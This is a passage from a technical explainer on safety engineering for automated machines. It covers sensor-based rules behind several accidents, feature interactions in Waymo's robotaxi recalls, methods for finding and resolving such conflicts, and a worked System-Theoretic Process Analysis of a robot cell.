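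Road testing would have been a poor way to discover the problem. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, a five-million-mile test would have had only a 5 to 39 per cent chance of producing at least one such collision.

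Koopman recommends assuming that the published investigation shows Cruise in the best possible light. That is a reason to doubt findings that favor Cruise, such as the one that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but less of a reason to doubt Exponent's statement that an attentive driver would not have driven on afterwards.

### Four rules and what broke them

| Case | Rule | Assumption | Situation that broke it |
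|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 2904 | Unlock the reversers when both struts are compressed, and the spoilers then or when the wheels spin fast | A landed aircraft loads both main gears or spins its wheels | A fast, banked landing on a wet runway |
| Ariane 501 | Shut down a guidance unit after any software error | The fault is random, so the spare still works | A faster rocket that caused the same error in both units |
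| ispace Mission 1 | Block the altitude sensor after a large disagreement | A large disagreement means a broken sensor | A three-kilometre drop at a crater rim |
| Cruise | Pull over after a side impact | Nobody is in front of the car or under it | A pedestrian under the car, in a collision classed as a side impact |

Three of the four rules were protections. The A320's lock guarded against spoilers deploying in the air, the Ariane shutdown against faulty hardware, and the ispace filter against a broken sensor. Designers tend to check whether a protection works when the danger is present, but these protections caused accidents by acting when the danger was absent.

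### Repairs that open new gaps

As an additional check, the A320's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could have helped the software detect the landing at Warsaw, but no threshold on its readings cleanly separates flying from rolling. It showed between 0 and 2 feet during the nine seconds in which the software registered no landing, and it had also shown 2 feet one second before the right wheels touched. If designers accepted 2 feet as proof of landing, the spoilers could open while the aircraft was still above the runway. That might only cause a hard landing, but a crew trying to climb away at that moment would need all the lift they had.

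Designers who use two sensors also have to decide what the software should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses one landing in 1,000 and falsely reports a landing on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other. If the software requires both to agree, it misses about two landings in 1,000 but makes a false report on only one flight in a million. If it accepts a report from either sensor, it misses only one landing in a million but makes a false report on about two flights in 1,000. The choice depends on which error is worse. The real figures are less favourable because a shared cause, such as a lightly loaded tyre, can make both sensors fail together.

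A sensor is also useless without a rule that uses it, as with Cruise's side camera. Cruise could have fitted a detector under the car and programmed the car not to move whenever the detector found something, but a cardboard box blown underneath would then strand the car.

Another repair is to make a rule depend on the machine's mode. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. On Ariane 5 this would have had no drawback. But a controller needs a signal to determine its mode, and that signal is usually a proxy as well. The A320's lock was already a mode-dependent rule, and it failed because the software couldn't detect that flight had ended. Similarly, ispace could loosen its filter near known cliffs, but the lander would have to determine its position.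 If its estimate were wrong by a few kilometres, the filter would be loose over flat ground, where it should catch a faulty sensor, and strict at the rim.

In some cases, people can supply the judgement that the control logic lacks. The Warsaw commission asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would release the spoilers and reversers whatever the sensors indicated. This would probably have helped at Warsaw, where the crew selected reverse thrust five seconds before the software allowed it. But it would also leave the crew's understanding of the situation as the last protection against using the reversers in flight. When the Warsaw crew selected reverse thrust, they had felt the right gear bounce and wrongly thought both sides were on the runway.

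The remaining option is to narrow the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the machine may be used. This takes little effort for reused designs, because engineers can compare the old limits with the new conditions on paper. The Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. If a maximum horizontal speed had been stated, engineers could have seen long before launch that Ariane 5's trajectory would exceed it. ispace could have kept its original landing site, or treated the new one as a reason to repeat the design review.

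A limit only works if someone notices when the machine crosses it. The A320 was not supposed to land with a tailwind of more than 10 knots. The Warsaw tower reported a wind of 25 km/h from 160 degrees, which on that runway would have been partly a headwind, but the report was out of date because a weather front was passing over the airport. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, but the crew didn't act on it. Even if a machine detects that it has left its operating domain, it still needs a safe way to respond while it is at speed or in the air.

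### Is there a response that is always safe?

For a car, the natural choice is to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless vehicle should reach after a failure, and Cruise's car was trying to reach one when it pulled over. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this need not be the least risky option available. The industry standard defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

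There is a good case for stopping and staying put after a collision. A stationary car can't drag anyone, and stopping gives people time to look. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If it had waited, they could have kept it there. Cruise's repair was a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The NTSB describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. That was an easier case because the student had got up and walked to the side of the road.

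Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car stops on a level crossing. Cruise's cars had previously blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of this may have encouraged the company to make its cars move off quickly. Sudden stops also endanger the traffic behind. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated unexpected braking by Cruise's cars and closed the inquiry after the company recalled the software and showed that hard braking had become less frequent.

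A simple comparison shows when each side is right. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or against it, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the road while a person checks. Waiting is better if

pH > B

After a collision with something that might be a pedestrian, p is far from negligible and H is very large, while B is small if a remote assistant answers within seconds. Koopman's recommendation of a brief wait for remote help is therefore sound here, even though it blocks some lanes. When a car merely hesitates at a traffic cone, p is close to zero, and B may be large if a fire engine is waiting behind it. B also grows by the minute if the car loses its connection, so a rule to wait for help must also cover the case where no help comes.

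Outside road traffic, "stop" is often impossible or means something else. The ispace lander almost stopped five kilometres above the ground and stayed up until its fuel ran out. On Ariane 5, the processor stopped while the rocket flew on without guidance. The Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. This would probably have saved the flight, because the calculation that failed had no use after lift-off and the units themselves were healthy. But the recommendation also fails as a universal rule, because Schiaparelli acted on a best available value that was wrong. Best-effort data is safe only if the receiving program can determine how good the data is and has a rule for using it.

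The safe response to trouble changes quickly during a landing. Before the wheels touch, it is usually to add power and climb away, but once the reversers are open, it is to stay on the runway and brake. The Warsaw commission judged that the crew of flight 2904 could still have gone around, but they had only seconds to decide, and during those seconds the software's landing status did not match the crew's understanding of whether the aircraft had landed.

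## When two correct functions conflict

A car should stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and it should also keep out of a bus's way. Waymo's driverless taxis had a function for each. In the autumn of 2025, some of the taxis slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its stop arm was still out. Engineers call this a feature interaction, meaning behaviour that appears only when functions run together.

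### From telephones to cars

Telephone engineers coined the term "feature interaction" in the 1980s, when phone companies were selling more and more optional services. Suppose a subscriber buys call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives, and call forwarding on busy, which sends the second call to another number. A busy line triggers both services, but only one can handle the second call. Services can also interact without competing for a call. If a parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number, and a friend forwards her own phone to that number, a call from the home phone to the friend reaches the blocked number even though both services are working as their subscribers intended.

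Some interactions are intended, such as emergency braking overriding cruise control, so engineers have to find the interactions and decide which ones they want.

The obvious method is to check the functions two at a time. With n functions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten functions make 45 pairs and 30 make 435. Checking them all is tedious but possible, at least if each pair needs only a few tests.

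Testing every pair of functions can still miss a conflict that needs three. Suppose Ann forwards her phone to Ben, Ben forwards his to Cara, and Cara forwards hers to Ann. With any two of these settings, every call reaches a phone that rings, but with all three, calls go round in a loop. A car can have the same problem when something falls onto the road ahead and its rules are not to hit obstacles, not to brake hard with a lorry close behind, and not to leave the lane. It can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. Thirty functions make 4,060 groups of three, which few teams could test by hand.

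### The bus that was also a priority vehicle

Waymo described the cause of the school-bus incidents in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a group that included public buses and school buses. A school bus with its lights flashing was therefore the subject of two rules:

- If the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, stay stopped.
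- If the car is impeding a priority vehicle, move.

The rules contradict each other only when both conditions hold at once. Both functions had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

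| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes before the arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police or school authorities issue 12 citations related to the behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers notice more cars passing buses and find the cause |
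| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the repair |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The release also included other school bus improvements, which the company did not describe.

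NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi came out of a side street, at right angles to the bus, and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down the bus's whole left side past the stop arm. This happened on 22 September, the same date as the event in Waymo's chronology. They may be the same event, but the car in Waymo's account only slowed to 5 mph and did not stop, and Waymo did not name the city.

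The position of the Atlanta car fits the stated cause well, since a car across the front of a bus could easily be taken for an obstruction, but this link is an inference. Waymo also did not say whether its cars had wrongly predicted that they were in the way. If they had, the prediction was a second fault. Otherwise, the two functions conflicted even though both had accurate information. The same rule was missing in either case, and Waymo's repair added it.

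Engineers could have written that rule beforehand, because both functions referred to the same vehicle and traffic law already settles which one prevails. It was harder to pick this pair out of several hundred before a change elsewhere triggered the conflict. A test of the two functions in July 2025 would probably have passed, because the old prediction method rarely or never made both conditions true. Prediction was in effect a third function in the conflict, and it was the one that changed, which is a reason to repeat such tests after every software change.

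Ordinary driving would have been a slow way to find the behaviour. According to NHTSA, Waymo drove about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations came in roughly 15 million miles, or one per 1.2 million. At that rate, a test fleet driving 100,000 miles would have had an 8 per cent chance of receiving at least one citation. The chance of seeing the behaviour was higher, since not every event led to a citation.

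### Did the repair work?

The repair was complete on 17 November 2025. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and wanted the taxis off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined to suspend service near schools and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But further incidents with Austin school buses occurred on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB began investigating the probable cause.

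On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the repair was complete. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

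A majority of incidents after the repair is compatible with a large improvement, though not with a complete cure, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose the later period contained five times as many encounters with school buses. If the repair had done nothing, 83 per cent of the incidents would fall in the later period. If it had cut the rate by 80 per cent, the incidents would be split evenly between the two periods.

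The January incidents could have happened with the new rule in place in at least two ways. The rule applies only if the software detects that the lights are flashing or the arm is out, so a car that misread them could drive past without breaking the rule. The bus rule might also have conflicted with another function that gave the car a reason to move. The published description resolves its conflict with only one function, so if the software had 30 functions, 28 possible conflicts would remain. Both explanations are guesses until the investigators report.

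The incident counts also measure different things. Waymo counted 12 citations, in all cities, that it traced to this one defect, while the Austin district counted 19 violations that it had documented, whatever their cause. Press reports still gave the figure as 19 in November 2026, but it was already in NHTSA's email a year earlier, so it can't include the January incidents.

### Construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals

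In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In the first six, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

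For the May events, Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a conflict between functions and the second a failure of perception, so the filing doesn't establish how many of the seven were conflicts, or whether any was purely a conflict. As far as Waymo described them, the Phoenix events were failures of recognition. The remedy addresses both causes by making the cars better at recognising construction zones, giving those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowing the cars when they might be in one.

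All the cars had the new software by 29 June, but a similar problem followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall over the closed-lane problem. No collisions had been reported, and the remedy was not finished.

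It filed a second recall the same day, for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. An order to stop should remain in force when the officer disappears behind a van, and the most likely explanation is that the software may have treated it as over. That would be the opposite of the Mars Polar Lander's error, which was to keep a signal it should have dropped.

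| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Evidence of a conflict between functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on before the bus retracts its arm | Waymo stated it |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | 3,791 | May slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads | Inference only |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters the zone at speed | Waymo stated it as one of two possible causes |
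| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters a closed lane and continues | Inference only |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | May not stay stopped after a hand signal | Inference only |

The flooded-lane entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A car that slows for water but doesn't stop might be trading off the danger of the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road, but Waymo does not claim this in its description of the defect.

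Most differences between the vehicle counts arise because the counts were made on different dates and cover different groups of cars. NHTSA's figure of 2,000 in October 2025 was an estimate, while Waymo, which owns every car, counted 3,067 for the recall two months later. The construction-zone recall covered only cars able to use freeways without a driver. The November total of 4,488 includes both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 for November instead, but that is exactly the June figure and the report probably reused it. The 2,895 in the school-bus query is 172 below the original recall, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of the cars.

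### Waymo's safety record

These recalls come from a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers do. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with human driving in the same five cities. It reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95 per cent. The latter figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three.

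The company produced these numbers itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

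Crash statistics can't show whether a conflict like the school-bus one exists. None of the 12 citations involved a collision, so none counts against Waymo in these comparisons. The danger is that, on rare occasions, a child will step out in front of the bus at the wrong moment. NHTSA's separate inquiry into the Santa Monica collision of January 2026 concerns a child who, by the agency's description, ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Nothing in that description suggests that two functions conflicted.

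Running the same program in every car both raises and lowers risk. One missing priority rule was present in 3,067 cars at once, which could never happen with human drivers, but Waymo installed the correction in all of them in only 12 days.

### Searching for conflicts in simulation

Neither road miles nor checks of pairs are enough, so researchers have tried using computers to search for harmful combinations. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) did this for two versions of an industrial self-driving system. Each had four functions: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Separate code decided which function's command reached the brakes and the accelerator.

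Their method works like breeding:

1. Generate a set of traffic scenes, with different roads, speeds and pedestrians.
2. Simulate each scene with all the functions switched on.
3. Score how close the scene came to trouble.
4. Keep the scenes with the best scores, alter and combine them, and repeat.

The score makes the search efficient. It combines three distances: how close the scene came to triggering each decision rule, how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, and how far the winning command was from overriding a safer one. For a school bus, the second distance could be the time between the bus retracting its arm and the car moving off. A car that waits three seconds scores closer to failure than one that waits ten, so the search varies the three-second scene further, even though neither car broke a safety requirement.

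With the combined score, the search found more than twice as many interaction failures as with scores based only on code coverage or only on closeness to a failure. Experts on the systems confirmed that the failures were real and that they had not found them by analysing the functions and their requirements. This is good evidence that, on a small scale, search can find faults that analysis misses. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 11 for four functions, counting pairs, threes and all four, to over a billion for thirty.

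The simulation must also include whatever triggers the conflict. A search on Waymo's software would have had to run the new prediction method and include a scene in which a car waits close to the front of a bus. If the search had used a simplified stand-in for the prediction method, it could have run for weeks without finding the conflict.

### Settling a conflict

The simplest remedy for a known conflict is a fixed priority, which is easy to state and to test. Waymo chose this for school buses. It would also work for the robot mower whose jam-recovery function restarted the blades after someone lifted it, because the lift function would always override jam recovery. In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) showed that a program can find the priority order. Their program changed the thresholds and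 the order of the decision rules, simulated the result, and kept the changes that removed failures, starting with the most severe. It repaired both four-function systems in less than 16 hours and did better than earlier repair methods. But the new order is tested only in the chosen scenes, and a change that removes one conflict can create another outside them.

A priority can also be wrong in some contexts. The construction-zone filing describes cars that may have ranked other hazards too high. On Leveson's train, either fixed order is dangerous, because the doors must normally stay shut between stations but must open there in a fire. *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) proposes setting a rule for each actuator instead of for each pair of functions. If several functions request different accelerations, for example, the car could take the lowest.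 The accelerator then needs only one rule, however many functions there are. This rule would have kept Waymo's cars stopped beside the bus, but it would also keep a car stopped on a level crossing.

The second approach is arbitration by risk, in which the machine estimates the expected harm of each action and chooses the least harmful. This works in situations that nobody ranked in advance, but the choice depends on the estimates. Suppose hitting a child counts as a harm of 10,000, holding up a bus counts as 1, and driving past a stopped bus has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a child. Driving on then has an expected harm of 0.5. If the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that the car is blocking the bus, waiting has an expected harm of 0.1, so the car waits. If an update raises that estimate to 90 per cent, the expected harm of waiting rises to 0.9 and the car drives on, although the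 children are in no less danger than before. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices, but a change in prediction could produce the school-bus behaviour in this way.

Raising the harm of hitting a child to a million would raise the expected harm of driving on to 50, and no estimate about the bus could outweigh that. But the arbitration would then behave like a fixed priority. The practical compromise is to fix the order where the law or the stakes rule out a trade-off, and to weigh risks elsewhere.

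The remaining approach relaxes requirements just enough for both functions to continue. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* because the usual methods keep one function running and switch the others off. Engineers write each requirement in a logic that covers time and measured quantities, so a program can calculate how far the machine is from meeting it. When two requirements clash during operation, the program temporarily weakens one or both. If one drone function must keep 10 metres from other aircraft and another must stay inside a boundary, the drone might accept 8 metres for a few seconds instead of leaving the area. The evidence comes from case studies with autonomous drones and is newer but narrower than the evidence from the experiments on cars.

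Relaxation suits requirements that come in degrees, such as distances, speeds and deadlines. A car can't partly stay stopped for a school bus. But it could relax the other rule, from "clear the way at once" to "clear the way once the arm has retracted". This wouldn't delay the bus, which won't move until then.

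## Finding unsafe commands with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers could have specified beforehand that Mars Polar Lander must ignore touchdown signals from 1,500 metres, or that Cruise's car must not move after hitting a person it cannot locate. To do so, they needed a way to reach those conditions without waiting for an accident. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for this. An analyst takes each command a controller can give and looks for situations in which giving or withholding it would be dangerous, even if nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps:

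1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which records who commands what and on what information.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could go wrong on its way.

An invented robot cell can illustrate all four. A robot arm loads parts behind a fence with one opening. The opening has a light curtain, a row of light beams with sensors that detect when something blocks them. The cell controller stops the robot when a person breaks the curtain, and the robot resumes when the curtain is clear again. The designers took "curtain clear" to mean "nobody inside", but a person can stand between the curtain and the robot.

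### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Two are enough for the cell:

- L-1: The robot injures or kills someone.
- L-2: The factory loses production.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case surrounding conditions:

- H-1: The robot moves while a person is within its reach (L-1).
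- H-2: The robot stands idle while the cell is empty and parts are waiting (L-2).

Without L-2, a robot that never moved would satisfy the analysis. The words "worst-case" matter because designers control only part of what happens. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, even if the wind blows out to sea.

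Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe hazards as states of the whole system and to keep the list to about seven to ten. "The light curtain fails" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is one possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who started from it would look for broken parts, even though the curtain in this cell works correctly.

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H-1 becomes the requirement that the robot must not move while a person is within its reach. To limit the damage if someone walks in while the robot is moving, a further constraint requires the arm to stop before the person can reach it.

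### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the controllers at the top and the physical process at the bottom. Commands run down and feedback runs up. In the cell, an operator starts and ends production, the cell controller sends Stop and Resume to the robot, and the curtain reports "broken" or "clear" to the cell controller. An arrow means only that a command or a reading can travel that way, not that the robot will carry out the command or that the reading will be right.

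To find out which feedback a controller needs, Leveson and Thomas start from its responsibilities. In their main example, an aircraft's brake controller must brake automatically after landing, so it has to know that the aircraft has landed, which it might learn from switches that detect weight on the wheels. The same exercise for the cell controller gives two rows:

| Responsibility | What the controller must know | Feedback it has |
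|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot when someone comes in | Someone is entering | Curtain broken |
| Restart the robot when the cell is empty | Nobody is inside | Curtain clear |

The curtain detects people crossing the opening, not people already inside, so its signal is the wrong feedback for deciding whether to restart. An alert analyst might find the flaw at this step, and one who misses it has another chance in the next.

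### Four ways a command can be unsafe

A command can lead to a hazard in four ways:

- The controller doesn't give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last of the four types applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. An analyst can still overlook an unsafe command.

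In the cell, Stop has a duration, because the controller applies the brakes until the arm is at rest. The robot then waits for Resume, which is a single message. The contexts in which each command is unsafe are:

| Type | Resume | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cell is empty and parts are waiting (H-2) | A person enters while the robot is moving (H-1) |
| Given | A person is in the opening or between curtain and robot (H-1) | The cell is empty and nobody is approaching (H-2) |
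| Too early | Before the last person has left (H-1) | While a person is still well outside the opening (H-2) |
| Too late | Long after the last person has left (H-2) | So late that a person reaches the arm before it is at rest (H-1) |
| Wrong order | After a Stop that the controller sent later (H-1) | Before a Resume that the controller sent earlier (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon | Not applicable | Braking ends before the arm is at rest (H-1) |
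| Held too long | Not applicable | Braking continues after the cell has emptied (H-2) |

The commands could arrive in the wrong order when one person leaves and another enters right after. The controller sends Resume and then Stop. If Stop arrives first, it has no effect because the robot is already stopped, and Resume then starts the arm with the second person inside.

A full statement of an unsafe control action names the source, the type, the control action and the context, followed by the hazard, as in "The cell controller (source) provides (type) Resume (control action) while a person is between the curtain and the robot (context) (H-1)." The context matters most because it specifies when Resume is unsafe, and designers would not have built the command into the cell if it were unsafe in every context.

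### Why the context must be the true state

The context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. For a controller that provides the Brake command, Leveson and Thomas accept "during a normal takeoff" as a context but reject "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". A wrong belief is only one possible cause of the command, and an analyst who writes it into the context will probably overlook the others.

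In the robot cell, this rule decides whether the analysis finds the gap at all. Suppose the analyst describes the contexts by the curtain's signal. Resume is then unsafe when the curtain is broken and safe when it is clear. These two lines cover every signal the curtain can send, and the existing program obeys both, so the analyst finds nothing wrong. If the contexts describe where the person is, the result changes:

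| Where the person is | Curtain signal | Is it hazardous to give Resume? | Is it hazardous to withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the cell | Clear | No | Yes (H-2) |
| In the opening | Broken | Yes (H-1) | No |
| Between curtain and robot | Clear | Yes (H-1) | No |

The curtain is clear both when the person is outside and when the person is next to the robot, but the two cases require different commands. A rule that uses only the curtain's present state can't be correct in both. The controller needs either a memory of earlier events or another signal.

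The same comparison works for other machines. If two situations require different commands but produce identical signals, the specification has a gap, even if the program follows it exactly. The car handbrake that released when the air conditioning started would fail this test.

### What a late Stop costs

"Too late" needs a number. Standards for machine safety supply one through the minimum distance between a light curtain and the danger behind it, which Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives as:

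S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the curtain's response time plus the longest time the machine takes to stop. C allows for how far part of the body can pass through the curtain before the curtain responds. It is 850 mm for a curtain that detects a whole body rather than a hand.

Suppose the curtain takes 20 ms to respond, the cell controller 30 ms and the arm 350 ms to come to rest. T is then 400 ms, and the curtain must be at least 1,600 × 0.4 + 850 = 1,490 mm from the robot's reach. Each extra 100 ms lets the person advance another 160 mm, so if a programmer adds a persistence check that waits 100 ms before accepting "broken", the required distance rises to 1,650 mm and a curtain mounted at 1,490 mm is too close. The change may look harmless in a review because it is meant only to filter out false alarms.

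The formula also contains the environment assumption that people walk. The standard behind it, from ISO (2010), does not consider people who run, jump or fall. In 400 ms, a person running at 4 m/s covers 1,600 mm, but the formula allows only 640 mm. STPA considers worst-case conditions, so an analyst should record the runner as a danger even if the cell complies with the standard. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) assumes the same walking speed for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. It also mentions additional distances that depend on the application and reflect the standard's 2025 edition, so a real cell could need more room than this one.

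A gap of 1.49 metres gives the robot time to stop, but it also leaves room for a person to stand in it after the curtain clears. The protection against a late Stop therefore creates the context in which Resume is unsafe. An engineer who analysed only Stop would have had no reason to notice this problem.

### Loss scenarios

For each unsafe command, the analyst then works out why the controller might give it. The controller may be broken, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match the world. The analyst also looks for ways a safe command could have no effect or the wrong effect.

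In their aircraft example, Leveson and Thomas ask why the brake controller might fail to brake after landing. It might register the aircraft as stopped, because the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid operation while the aircraft is still moving. It might also register the aircraft as airborne, because a wet runway or a crosswind has prevented the touchdown signal. Both a wet runway and a crosswind were present in the 1993 Warsaw accident. But the handbook's introduction describes an accident of this kind, so the match doesn't show that STPA would have predicted it.

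The cell has at least four scenarios:

- **A person behind the curtain.** A technician walks in to free a jammed part. The robot stops, the curtain clears behind her, and the controller takes the cell to be empty. It sends Resume while her hands are on the part.
- **A power cut.** The power fails while the technician is inside. When it returns, the controller starts with "nobody inside" as its default value. The curtain is clear, so it sends Resume.
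- **A slow message.** The controller sends Stop on time, but a busy network delays it by 200 ms. The technician gets 320 mm further than the designers allowed for.
- **A heavy part.** Stop arrives on time, but the arm is carrying a heavier part than the one engineers used to measure its stopping time. It needs 500 ms to come to rest instead of 350.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causes, such as "power failure" or "message delayed", instead of writing out what happens. A list doesn't show how causes combine. For example, the default value can cause harm only if the power fails while someone is inside the cell.

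### The constraint on Resume

Inverting the unsafe control action gives a constraint: the cell controller must not provide Resume while a person is in the cell. This is correct, but like the zoo's rule about visitors entering, it has to be restated in signals the controller can read:

*The cell controller must not send Resume unless someone has pressed the reset button outside the cell and nothing has broken the curtain since.*

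The technician can't reach the button from inside. She has to walk out, which breaks the curtain, and then press the button. If a colleague walks in after that, the curtain breaks again and the press is cancelled. The rule also covers the power cut, provided the controller erases any stored press when it starts up.

Counting people in and out would be a weaker repair. If two people walk in side by side, they break the curtain once, and the count returns to zero when the first of them leaves.

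The reset rule adds the assumption that whoever presses the button has checked that the cell is empty. Since Reset is a command and the person who presses it is a controller, the analyst goes back to the third step and writes, "The operator provides Reset while a person is in the cell (H-1)." In one scenario, a colleague presses the button while the technician is kneeling behind the robot. In another, someone tapes the button down to save time. The cell's controller can guard against the tape by accepting only a new press.

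The kneeling technician is harder to protect. The factory could put the button where the whole cell is in view, or install a scanner that covers the floor inside. A scanner detects much more directly whether anyone is inside, but a forgotten toolbox could also keep the robot idle, which is H-2. The button relies on the person pressing it being able to see the whole cell, but that is at least easy to check by standing next to it and looking for hidden corners.

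### Generating the contexts systematically

The robot cell has few enough contexts that an analyst can find them by hand, but this becomes unreliable when a command depends on five or six conditions. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) therefore splits each context into variables with a fixed set of values. A program generates every combination of values, and engineers only have to mark the hazardous ones.

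His example is a train door controller, with the same two rules as Leveson's train and a third, that the doors must not close on a person. In the version in his slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, the controller needs five pieces of information. Four have two possible values: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. The fifth is the state of the door, which can be open, closed or partly open. That makes 2⁴ × 3 = 48 contexts. The controller has four commands, each of which it can give or withhold, so the full table has 48 × 4 × 2 = 384 rows.

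Many rows can be merged because some variables make no difference, so five rows are enough for giving the Open command. Thomas adds columns for "too early" and "too late" to find hazards that a yes-or-no answer would miss. For example, opening the doors is right when the train is stopped in an emergency, but opening them late is hazardous.

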